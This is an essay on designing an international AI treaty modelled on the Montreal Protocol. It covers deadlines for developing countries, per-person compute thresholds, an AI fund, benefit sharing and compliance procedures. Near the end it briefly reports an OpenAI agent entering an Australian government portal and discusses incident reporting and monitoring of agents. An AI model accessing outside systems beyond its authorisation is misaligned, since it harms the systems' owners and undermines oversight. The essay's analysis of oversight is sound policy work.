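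### Ten more years

Under the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country qualified for later deadlines if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. It could make each cut ten years later than the main schedule required, but could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person in the meantime. The United States used more than a kilogram of CFCs per person in 1986.

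The parties gave developing countries a separate schedule, with its own binding dates, for chemicals added later. The table shows when production and consumption had to end, apart from exempted uses. The treaty requires cuts in HFCs but not a full phase-out, so the last row gives the final limit as a share of each country's baseline.

| Chemicals | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
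| Halons | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl bromide | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | 2020 | 2030 |
| HFCs | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045, or 15% from 2047 for a group that includes India |

The gap between developed and developing countries' CFC phase-outs grew to fourteen years because the ten-year delay ran from the date set in London, 2000, not the earlier one set in Copenhagen. After the delay, developing countries had the same obligations as developed ones, except that most may keep using slightly more HFCs.

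The current text of UNEP's *Article 5* also makes developing countries' ability to comply depend on the money and technology they receive. A party that cannot make a cut because this help was inadequate may notify the secretariat. The other parties then cannot start the compliance procedure against it until they have met and decided what to do.

Article 5 status has been long-lasting. The consumption test applied only until 1999, and South Korea and the United Arab Emirates stayed in the group as they grew rich. The parties can also add a country to the group, as they did with Turkmenistan in 2004, according to UNEP's *Information provided by the Parties in accordance with Article 7* (2005).

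### What the delay cost

Consumption in some developing countries rose a good deal before their limits began. UNEP compared consumption in 1986 and 1997, two years before the Article 5 freeze on CFCs. All figures are in ODP-tonnes.

| CFCs | 1986 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption, all Article 5 parties | 131,023 | 139,908 |
| Production, all Article 5 parties | 56,068 | 110,080 |
| Consumption, China | 29,237 | 51,076 |
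| Production, China | 11,540 | 50,324 |
| Consumption, India | 2,202 | 6,703 |
| Production, India | 2,202 | 23,658 |
| Consumption, Mexico | 8,818 | 4,057 |
| Consumption, developed countries | 918,173 | 23,748 |

Between 1986 and 1997, consumption in the Article 5 group rose by about 7%, or 9,000 tonnes, while developed countries cut theirs by nearly 900,000 tonnes. These totals are only roughly comparable because several countries, including Nigeria, reported nothing for 1986. The small rise understates the effect of the delay. If developing countries had also stopped in 1996, they would have consumed almost nothing in 1997, so the delay added about 140,000 tonnes in that year alone, or 13% of world consumption in 1986.

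The ozone layer could withstand the delay because the damage depends on the total amount of gas, and that total was falling fast. The delay also helped bring in countries that might otherwise have stayed out and made more of the gas.

The treaty's baseline rule was a weaker feature. Each Article 5 party's CFC limits started from its average consumption in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A country that expanded its industry until 1997 could get a higher starting limit. The ceiling hardly restrained the largest countries, since 0.3 kilograms per person would have let China consume about 373,000 tonnes, more than the United States did in 1986. If an AI treaty based chip quotas on a country's stock in some future year, every government would have a reason to buy chips before then.

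### Which AI duties could differ

Later deadlines are only one way to treat countries differently. A treaty can also give some states permanently lighter duties, as the Kyoto Protocol did when it set emission targets only for developed countries. Or it can write one rule for all states that applies only above a certain size, as the EU does with its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An AI treaty could use all three for different duties:

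| Duty | Difference allowed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring large clusters of chips | None | Most countries have few such sites, and each needs only a short declaration |
| National statistics on chip imports and stocks | Later deadline | Customs offices must first learn to tell AI chips from other electronics |
| Licensing AI developers | Size threshold | A country without large developers does not need a licensing office |
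| Testing models for safety | Lighter duty | A country can rely on another member's tests or on a shared institute |
| Limit on large training runs | None | A single run could cause the harm |

Developing countries should have to declare their clusters from the first day, because a delay of even one year would leave time for a banned training run. At half their rated speed, 100 H100s would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight months. Declaring a cluster is also much less work than counting every AI chip that crosses a border.

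The lighter duty on testing should be optional. Relying on the American or British institute would save a small country money, but other countries would resent the dependence. In *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express, an Indian defence and technology adviser urges India to strengthen its own AI Safety Institute so that Indian evaluators help to shape the tests.

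An AI treaty could also copy the rule that suspends the compliance procedure when promised help does not arrive. The rule would suit reporting customs statistics but not the training limit, because a state needs no money or technology to refrain from a large training run. It does, however, need inspectors to make sure nobody else carries one out on its territory.

### A threshold per person

A direct copy of Article 5 would set a threshold for AI compute per person. That threshold could be based on the world average. UNEP's totals for CFCs and halons imply average consumption of about 0.25 kilograms per person in 1986, so Article 5's threshold of 0.3 kilograms was about a fifth above the average.

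Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 for every thousand people. A threshold a fifth higher would be 2.5. The table applies this threshold to the national shares that Epoch AI estimated from customs records. It also includes a higher share for China, 15%, from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of GPU clusters. This figure is less reliable because the count covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity and Epoch AI has since retired it.

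| Place | H100-equivalents | Per thousand people | Under 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (72%) | 12.3 million | 36 | No |
| China (10%) | 1.7 million | 1.2 | Yes |
| China (15%) | 2.6 million | 1.8 | Yes |
| All other countries together (18%) | 3.1 million | 0.5 | Yes, on average |

China would qualify on either estimate, and would still qualify if its share were about 11%, as Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates when measuring by electrical power. The world's stock of AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so the parties would have to keep raising the threshold or nearly every country would soon exceed it. If they kept it a fifth above the world average per person, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would qualify until it held about 20% of the world's AI compute.

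India has slightly more people than China, so it too could host a fifth of the world's AI compute and still be exempt. A fifth of today's total is about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. At half their peak speed, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in a little over three days. Even a country of one million people could own 2,500 H100s under the threshold, enough to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine days.

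The UAE, with about 11 million people, would lose its exemption at about 27,500 H100-equivalents, which would fit in one fairly small data centre. Many of the chips in the country might belong to foreign companies and serve foreign customers. Epoch AI finds that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's location does not determine who owns or can use it. The ozone formula avoided most of this problem by subtracting exports. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to decide whether a chip in Abu Dhabi that serves users in Paris counts towards the UAE's total.

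A per-person threshold shows roughly how much AI a population has, which helps decide who deserves help or more time for paperwork, but it is a poor guide to who could train a dangerous model. The parties could add a second test based on a country's total compute, for example by barring any state with more than 1% of the world's AI compute from claiming later deadlines. That would exclude China but leave most developing countries eligible. Unlike the ozone test, both tests would need to be repeated every year.

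### The risk of one exempt country

The main objection to copying Article 5 is that ozone damage and AI risk build up differently. Each country's extra CFCs added slightly to gradual damage, and the parties could make up for them with faster cuts elsewhere. If a training run in one country produced a model that could help make a biological weapon, safe conduct in 190 other countries would not offset the risk. The owner could also copy the model abroad within hours.

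Companies would have good reason to move to an exempt country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre one year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the site's life. If treaty licensing caused a similar delay, a country without licensing would look very attractive. Carnegie already ranks the UAE and the United States as the most competitive places to build data centres.

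CFC production is a partial warning about giving developing countries more time. Article 5 parties' share of the world's CFC production rose from 5% in 1986 to 70% in 1997, mostly because factories closed in rich countries. The delay was meant to cover only "basic domestic needs", but by 1997 India's net exports were more than two-thirds of the CFCs it made.

Defenders of a delay can reply that most states have no frontier training to exempt. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all estimated frontier training compute in August 2026. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) finds that only 56 countries have a machine on the Top500 list of supercomputers, and that four countries hold 74% of the listed capacity. The list misses many commercial AI clusters, but both sources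 show that computing capacity is concentrated in a few countries. If Malawi took five years to set up a licensing office, the delay would barely reduce safety.

I find this reply convincing for administrative duties, but it does not justify a delay on the training limit. It is based on where companies train models today, when the rules are much the same everywhere, and an exemption would change where they want to train.

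The distribution is also changing. The Europe 2031 forecast lists planned gigawatt-scale data centres in the UAE (5 gigawatts), India (5), South Korea (4), Canada (3.6), Saudi Arabia (3.5) and Brazil (2.5). All but Canada are Article 5 parties under the ozone treaty. Developers may never build some of the sites, but an AI treaty that borrowed the ozone list would exempt about 20 of the 24 planned gigawatts.

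The same training limit could therefore apply everywhere from the first day, while developing countries got more time for duties that need new offices and trained staff. The limit would have little effect on most of these countries, since nobody there is training models of that size. A government planning a large data centre would lose more and be more likely to object.

### What developing countries ask for

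Governments of developing countries have mostly asked for access to AI and more say in decisions about it. The African governments that adopted the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in 2025 stressed the technology's "transformative potential" and wanted to build their own skills, data and computing capacity. In July 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance centred on the United Nations and for fair access to the technology.

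According to the Indian Express column, China presents AI as a development right and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which many developing countries find attractive. The column recommends that India join any open framework but accept oversight only in return for fair access to compute and models. India has taken a similar position on climate. In The New Indian Express, Durwood Zaelke and Zerin Osho call the principle that "greater ambition must come with the means to deliver it" a fundamental Indian demand. They think the Montreal Protocol's record supports this principle.

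Developing countries do not all agree about limits on AI. South Africa and the UAE supported the September 2026 call for human control of AI, but India did not. Many have had little say in the debate. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important forums.

A common fear is that limits adopted now would preserve the lead of the countries that already have advanced AI. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks 185 government projects to build national AI capacity and finds that some governments see danger in depending on the United States or China. By the figures above, the United States has more than 70 times as much AI compute per person as the world outside the two leading countries. Freezing the number of chips in each country would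 make that gap permanent.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn the same complaint for decades, because it lets the five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them and bars every other member from acquiring any. India has always refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory.

The ozone treaty largely avoided this grievance because rich countries cut first and nearly every country was heading towards zero. A single limit on the size of training runs would come closer to that arrangement than national chip quotas would. It would stop xAI from training another model on the scale of Grok 4, while forbidding almost nothing that anyone in Kenya or Bangladesh does now. But American and Chinese companies would keep the models they trained before the limit. Unless the treaty also restricted those models or gave other members access to them, the leaders would keep an advantage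 that no one else could legally match.

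## Could a fund like the ozone fund share the benefits of AI?

Developing countries that accept limits on AI are likely to ask for money and technology in return, as they did over CFCs. The Multilateral Fund met that demand by paying their extra costs of giving up the chemicals. An AI fund could likewise pay the extra costs of inspectors and customs systems. The ozone formula would not work for a country that gave up building frontier models, because nobody can audit what it would have gained by building them.

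### How the ozone fund pays

Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" that developing countries face in complying. Developed countries contribute according to the scale used to divide the UN's budget, which mostly follows national income. The largest contributor's share is capped at 22%. The money must come on top of existing aid, and a donor may spend up to a fifth of its contribution on projects it runs itself.

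An Executive Committee of fourteen members, seven from developed countries and seven from developing ones, approves the fund's spending. It normally decides by consensus. If it votes, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members, including a majority of each group, so either group can block a grant but neither can approve one alone. The UN's development, environment and industrial development bodies and the World Bank prepare projects with governments and carry them out.

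An incremental cost is what compliance adds to a company's or government's spending, after subtracting any savings. If a refrigerator factory pays $5 million for CFC-free equipment that saves $1 million in running costs, the grant is $4 million. If the equipment instead raises running costs by $500,000, the grant is $5.5 million.

The committee also adopted rules to limit claims. It reduces each grant by the share of the factory that companies from developed countries own, so a quarter share would cut the $4 million grant to $3 million. In 1995 it set ceilings for each industry, including $13.76 per kilogram of CFC for household refrigerators, so a factory that used 250 tonnes a year could receive at most $3.44 million. The committee also refused to pay for converting any capacity installed after 25 July 1995, which stopped companies from building CFC factories in order to be paid for changing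 them.

### What the money has bought

According to the Multilateral Fund, the parties adopted a budget of between $450 million and $573 million for every three-year period from 1994 to 2023. They then adopted a record $965 million for 2024–2026. The twelve budgets since 1991 add up to about $6.2 billion, but this total counts some money twice because a budget can include sums left over from the previous one. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since the mid-1990s, so the 2024–2026 budget was worth slightly less than the $510 million adopted for 1994–1996.

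In Kigali, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, a 28% cut. Only $360 million of it, or $120 million a year, is new money, and the rest is carried over. The Environmental Investigation Agency had recommended a sum close to the previous record, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat calls the agreed package adequate. The carry-over is weak evidence that countries needed less, because slow project approvals would also leave money unspent.

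The strongest evidence for the fund's results comes from CFC factories. In 1999 the committee agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close theirs in stages. That was about $3 per kilogram of 1997 production for China and $3.50 for India. Auditors checked output before the committee released each instalment, and both countries closed the factories before the 2010 deadline. However, scientists later traced new CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, so at least some illegal production began there after the fund had paid for closure.

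The fund's effect on HFCs is harder to judge. By October 2026 the committee had approved first-stage plans for 91 countries at a total cost of $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million each, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Almost all parties had met their first targets, and consumption in developing countries had started to fall in 2023. But the first target for most developing countries is only a freeze, at a level that includes a generous allowance for the HCFCs they used to consume. Most of the plans are also too recent to have caused a fall that began in 2023.

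A more serious criticism is that the fund sometimes paid for the wrong substitute. Many factories used its grants to move from CFCs to HCFCs or HFCs, and the parties later limited both. The fund then had to help pay for a second conversion.

### The UN's proposed AI fund

In September 2024, experts appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a global AI fund to address gaps in capacity and collaboration, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. Governments responded cautiously. In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of the same month, they asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account. The request appears in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*.

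Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Countries in the lowest tier need a minimum capacity in computing, data, skills and the reuse of existing models. Private investors will rarely provide it, because the returns are too low for the risk. The report suggests a small amount of local computing power, supplemented by cloud services, which governments could pay for from their own revenue, aid or philanthropy. It estimates that 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, compared with 59% of all UN members.

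Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists options including co-financing with development banks, grants that depend on results, AI development bonds and debt forgiveness. None of them would oblige governments to contribute.

Guterres then announced consultations on a Global Fund for AI Capacity Development, in a speech published by the United Nations. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he gave a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Berker, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*, 2026). On 23 November he still described the fund as something he had proposed (WAM, *UN chief urges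 global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will probably have to raise the money.

A related network for training and cooperation has made more progress and now has 27 centres in five regions. Participants at the November summit in Barbados also proposed regional pools of AI chips funded by governments, businesses and philanthropies, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

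Three billion dollars is about half of everything the ozone parties have budgeted since 1991, but at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, it would buy only about 96,000 chips, less than 0.6% of the world's stock. That would leave nothing for the buildings or electricity to run them.

The proposed AI fund has little in common with the ozone fund beyond moving money to poorer countries, because the ozone fund pays for compliance with limits and the AI fund comes with none. The UN's scheme could even work against an AI treaty, because its top tier consists of countries that can train large models. A fund under a treaty that capped training would have to help countries reach the lower tiers but not the top one.

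### Paying for a gain that never happened

A refrigerator factory that used CFCs could buy new equipment and keep making refrigerators. The owner had invoices, the agencies knew what similar equipment cost elsewhere, and the factory's claim on the fund ended once it had converted. A country that agrees not to train frontier models has no such replacement to buy. If its government claimed that a national model would have added $10 billion to the economy, and a donor answered that the project would have failed, neither could prove it.

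Ecuador sought payment for similar restraint. In 2007 it offered to leave the oil beneath part of the Yasuní rainforest in the ground if other countries paid it about $3.6 billion, half the revenue it expected to lose. By 2013 it had received around $13 million, and President Correa gave up the plan.

Payments based on anything other than cost can also encourage the activity they are meant to stop. Under the Kyoto Protocol's carbon market, factories in developing countries earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that the credits would be worth €4.7 billion, for work that cost less than €100 million. Some factories could earn more from destroying the by-product than from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more of both. If an AI fund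 paid for cancelled training projects, governments would have a reason to announce projects that they could then cancel. A cut-off date like the ozone fund's 1995 one would be little help, because inspectors can't check a planned project on site as they can a factory.

Under a single cap on the size of training runs, most developing countries would lose little, but they might still want something in return for letting the leaders keep their existing models. Money or access offered for that reason would be an incentive to join, and governments would have to bargain over the amount. Expert panels could not calculate it the way they could calculate what a refrigerator factory needed.

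Paying incremental costs would still work for the administrative side of an AI treaty. A country with two data centres might need $3 million for equipment to monitor chips and $2 million to train customs and licensing staff. An auditor can check both figures. A hundred such countries would need $500 million, about the size of a typical ozone budget. Such payments could make a treaty work in poorer countries, even if they did not persuade a reluctant government to join.

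### What members could share

Claire Dennis and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI (such as compute), access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. They warn that some forms of sharing could spread dangerous capabilities. The three benefit protocols that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, on safe tools, public goods and economic gains, cover similar kinds of sharing.

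| What members share | Main security risk | What members could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The government spends it on a banned project | Pay in instalments after audits |
| Chips | The owner trains above the cap or resells them | Allow them only in monitored sites |
| Computing time | A customer trains a banned model remotely | Monitor the work and cut off the customer |
| Use of a model on its developer's servers | Users get help with a weapon, or train another model on the answers | Filter requests and close accounts |
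| A copy of the model itself | The recipient removes its safeguards and passes it on | Very little, once the file has left |
| Safety expertise | Tests for dangerous abilities show people how to bring them out | Publish the methods and restrict the most sensitive questions |

The regional chip pools are meant to help, but they could quickly become a security problem. If the 96,000 chips were split equally among five regions, each would have about 19,200. Running at half their rated speed, one region's chips could reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 hours. The pools would therefore need the same monitoring as any commercial data centre.

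Computing time would be safer to share than chips, because the provider can stop a job or close an account. It is also a weaker benefit, since the recipient could lose access in a dispute unrelated to AI safety. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, which rented computing time would not allow. Sharing models that developers have already published would come closer and add little risk, because anyone can download them. Many countries would still need help adapting the models to local languages and paying for the chips to run them.

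Safety expertise is probably the best thing to share first. A country that can test the AI models its hospitals buy benefits at once, and the other members gain more people who can recognise a dangerous system. However, sharing expertise would not satisfy a government that wanted a share of the profits, and few countries would join a treaty for training alone.

### Should access depend on compliance?

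The ozone fund has tied much of its money to results. In its long-term agreements, a government receives each instalment only after meeting its consumption limits, and the fund's committee can deduct a set amount for every kilogram above them. Computing time would suit this approach well, because a treaty body could allocate it monthly and reduce the allocation of a country that refused inspections. It could not take back an AI model that the country had already copied.

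Cutting off all access would punish patients and pupils for their government's decisions. Members could instead guarantee a basic amount of access for health care and education, and make only larger allocations conditional. They would also need a reliable way to decide when to cut access. Giving donors and recipients equal seats on the committee that decides would reassure developing countries, but the committee would have little control if the company or government that owns the servers could switch them off without its approval.

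Nuclear energy offers a partial answer. Countries that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched fuel in Kazakhstan. A country with a clean inspection record can buy from the reserve if its normal supply fails, which gives it less reason to build an enrichment plant. An AI treaty body could similarly own a data centre and guarantee service to members that complied with the treaty. The data centre would be more expensive to maintain than the fuel reserve, because stored uranium remains usable for decades and AI chips become obsolete within a few years.

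### Who would pay?

The table divides Guterres' $3 billion target in three ways. The first follows the ozone fund's rules, under which China counts as a developing country and owes nothing. The second applies the UN's budget scale to every country, and the third uses the estimated national shares of AI compute given earlier.

| Basis | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone fund's rules | $660 million | Nothing | $2.34 billion |
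| UN budget scale | $660 million | $600 million | $1.74 billion |
| Share of AI compute | $2.16 billion | $300 million | $540 million |

The compute basis seems fairest, since it charges the countries that gain most from AI, but it depends heavily on the United States. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Trump administration would be unlikely to agree to pay the largest share of a UN fund.

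Voluntary contributions would avoid that fight but might raise little money. At the November 2026 climate conference, governments pledged $50.2 million to the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, against a yearly target of at least $300 million. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*. Spain gave more than half of the total, so a change in Spanish policy could halve the fund's income. Assessed shares protected the ozone fund better, though the cut in Kigali shows that donors can still reduce the total they divide.

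Companies could also contribute to the fund, and many would benefit from having more customers. At the Barbados summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI needed to spread faster in the global South, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A company might prefer to give credits for its own cloud service, which cost it less than their list price and make recipients dependent on it. The Multilateral Fund accepts contributions in kind only in certain circumstances, and an AI fund should be at least as strict. President Macron suggested a stronger form of pressure in a video message to the summit, arguing that access to markets should depend on accepting a set of AI security principles. Governments could also make access depend on contributing to the fund.

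*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed a longer-term commitment, in which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing until its yearly profit exceeds 0.1% of world output. It then owes 1% of the profit above that level, with much higher rates for far larger profits. If world output were $120 trillion, a company that made a profit of $150 billion would owe $300 million. A company that spent all its revenue on data centres would owe nothing, even if its models were very powerful.

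A levy on chips would be easier to collect, because so few companies design them. Around 10 million H100-equivalents entered use in 2025, so a levy of $100 on each, roughly 0.3% of the price of an H100, would have raised about $1 billion. Charging companies under a treaty has a precedent, since firms that receive large quantities of oil by sea pay directly into international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills.

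Income from a levy can also collapse. The Adaptation Fund originally relied on a 2% share of the Kyoto Protocol's carbon credits, and had to turn to government pledges after the price of those credits fell by more than 90%. A chip levy would have a similar weakness under a treaty that slowed chip purchases, because the fund's income would fall as the limits took effect.

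## What should happen when a country fails to comply?

Even with money and training, some governments will miss deadlines under an AI treaty, and a few may cheat. The ozone parties refer failures to a committee that tries to help the country before anyone considers a penalty. This has usually worked, though often slowly. A similar committee for AI could deal with late reports and weak regulators, but it could not stop a secret training run, which might finish before the committee met.

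### How the ozone procedure works

The negotiators of 1987 did not have time to write a compliance procedure. According to Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, the United States proposed a detailed one late in the talks, and some Europeans saw it as a tactic to clutter the agenda. The parties adopted an interim version in 1990 and a fuller one in 1992. The current text, from 1998, is on UNEP's website. A case goes through five steps:

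1. Every party reports its production, imports and exports for each year by the end of the following September.
2. A case can begin in three ways. The secretariat may notice a possible breach in the data and ask for an explanation, another party may complain in writing with evidence, or a government may report that it cannot comply despite its best efforts.
3. The Implementation Committee, ten parties elected for two years, looks for the facts and causes. It normally meets twice a year, and can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it.
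4. The committee and the government usually agree a plan of action, with a limit for each year until the country complies again.
5. The Meeting of the Parties decides whether to adopt the committee's recommendation, and the committee then checks the country's data against the plan.

A government under review may take part in the committee's discussion, but not in writing or adopting the recommendation. When the parties were planning the procedure in 1991, they called the committee an "advisory and conciliatory body" and kept final decisions for themselves, in a decision published by UNEP. UNEP's *Annex V* lists what they can do:

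- **Help:** money, technology, training, and assistance with collecting data.
- **Caution:** a formal warning.
- **Suspension:** the loss of specific rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade in the chemicals or to receive money from the fund.

The committee also depends on the parties to fill its seats. In Nairobi in November 2025, the Eastern European group put forward no candidate, so Czechia nominated itself. Two representatives objected that Czechia wanted to exclude five Central Asian countries from the group, according to UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The secretariat confirmed that the committee could still meet with the five members who were halfway through their terms. An AI treaty would also need to let its committee meet with seats empty, because a government under suspicion would have a reason to keep them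 that way.

### Russia and its neighbours

The procedure's first serious test came in 1995, when Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine told the other parties that they would miss the 1 January 1996 deadline for ending CFC use. Their economies had shrunk after the end of communism, and as developed countries under the treaty they were not eligible for money from the Multilateral Fund. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine had a harder task than Poland and Bulgaria because they needed expensive projects, and Russia also had factories that made CFCs.

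The parties decided each case separately in Vienna that December. They supported international aid for Russia but tied it to regular reports on its progress, and they allowed Russia to export CFCs only to other former Soviet states. They adopted the decision despite Russia's objection to the export restriction. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund that could aid countries the Multilateral Fund could not, released money only if the committee approved a country's plan.

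Russia accepted a revised plan with dated targets in 1998, and donor governments agreed to help pay for closing the factories. Production stopped in December 2000, almost five years late. Meanwhile, smugglers sold Russian CFCs in Western countries that had already banned new production.

The parties got a large producer to stop without losing it as a member. They used conditional funding and an export limit as well as patience, so the case does not show that help alone is enough.

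### Why help comes first

The lawyers Abram and Antonia Handler Chayes made the best-known argument for this approach in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that governments rarely join a treaty intending to break it, and that most breaches come from problems penalties don't fix, such as unclear rules, a lack of money or skills, and the time it takes to make changes.

The committee's recent cases mostly fit this account. UNEP's *List of implementation committee recommendations* shows that at its second meeting of 2025 the committee dealt with six countries that had broken their limits or plans. Five of them, North Korea, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan, Zambia and Mali, are poor or very small. The sixth, Israel, had reported excess consumption of HCFCs, and the committee asked it for a plan by the end of March 2026. Earlier in 2025 the committee had congratulated Libya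 on returning to compliance under a 2015 plan.

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is often high because treaties require little. They argued that a treaty needs penalties where a government would gain by cheating. Victor's evidence from the ozone treaty partly supports them. He found that the committee had direct influence only where a country could comply fairly easily. By questioning governments that had persistently failed to send data, it got about half of them to produce some. When the parties threatened to cut off Mauritania's money from the fund, the results were almost immediate.

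The parties have combined help with a threat in dealing with North Korea. Its plan allowed it to consume 58.00 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs and produce 24.80 in 2021. It reported consuming 58.03 and producing 24.81, and in 2025 the committee was still asking for an explanation. It also exceeded its limits in 2023 and 2024. The parties had already warned that they might have exporting countries stop supplying it. North Korea could not easily ignore this warning, since by its own figures it imported more than half of the HCFCs it used in 2021.

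Help therefore seems to work best when the government knows it could lose something by doing nothing. Few governments would object to help, but many might object to letting a majority of other states suspend their rights. The legal study *New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy* argues that the legitimacy of newer procedures depends on their helping states comply and ruling out far-reaching suspensions. If an AI treaty needed heavier penalties, its members would do better to write them into the text that parliaments ratify than to leave them to a later vote.

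The procedure also relies mainly on what governments report. No government had reported the CFC-11 emissions that scientists announced in 2018 and investigators later traced to China, according to the Stimson Center.

### Four kinds of AI breach

| Breach | Usual cause | Could a helping committee handle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing reports | Too few staff, or poor customs data | Yes, unless the gap conceals a large cluster |
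| Weak national regulator | Lack of money, skills or legal powers | Yes, if someone else watches the large sites meanwhile |
| Company breaking its government's rules | Commercial pressure, or carelessness | Only after the government has stopped the company |
| Deliberate secret training run | A decision by the government | No |

Late reports are the violations most similar to those the ozone committee routinely handles. If a country reports its chip imports six months late, the treaty body can sensibly respond with questions and a training grant. But if a government fails to declare a large computing cluster on time, the treaty body should send inspectors at once.

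A country with a weak regulator would need a plan much like those that ozone treaty parties agree. If it had three large data centres and no licensing office, it might have three months to list the chips, six to hire staff and a year to issue its first licences. In the meantime, inspectors from other members would need to fill in, or some of the chips would have to be turned off. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, if the treaty's technical body cannot be confident that chips are being used only for permitted work, their owner must power them off and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

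When a company breaks the rules, the committee would need to find out whether its government tried to stop it. The same draft requires a government that discovers a banned run to report it and halt it at once. The committee could check how quickly the government acted, whether it let inspectors in, and whether any fine was large enough to matter. It would also have to consider whether the government was using the company as cover. The committee should treat a government that reports a breach and opens the site more gently than one that waits for a foreign intelligence service to find the breach. Otherwise governments would have little reason to report their own companies.

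A government that orders a secret training run is able to comply and has decided not to, so a committee meant to help countries comply has nothing useful to offer it. The procedure would also be too slow. Under the ozone rules, a complaint can take six months to reach the committee, which may not meet for several more months, and the parties decide only once a year. Ten thousand H100s at half their rated speed would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.3 days, well before the committee met.

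### When a company learns of an incident first

Companies will often know about a dangerous event before any government does, and sometimes they learn of it late themselves. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September.

The deadline for reporting an incident usually starts when the company discovers it. In this case it would have started only in August, so even an immediate report would have reached Australia about two months after the event. A treaty would therefore need to require monitoring as well as reporting. For example, it could give developers one week to review the records of agents that can reach outside systems, and three days to warn an affected government after finding an intrusion.

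The treaty should also specify who gets the warning. National governments report ozone data to the secretariat. If AI incidents were reported the same way, the warning would pass through the developer's own government, which might want to protect a leading company. A developer could instead notify the affected country, its own government and the treaty secretariat at the same time.

The leaders who signed the nonbinding September call for control of frontier models wanted countries to share reports of serious safety incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also wanted countries to explore a UN institution that could bring governments together when AI systems crossed defined capability thresholds.

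On 9 November President Macron announced a Paris declaration with more detailed promises. Canada, France, Norway and several other countries signed it, as did companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Global News reports that it provides for early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and a public store of non-sensitive risk assessments in a common format. Companies also agreed to allow some independent tests and to shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

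The French presidency's communiqué gives neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but it would not work without regulators to follow it up.

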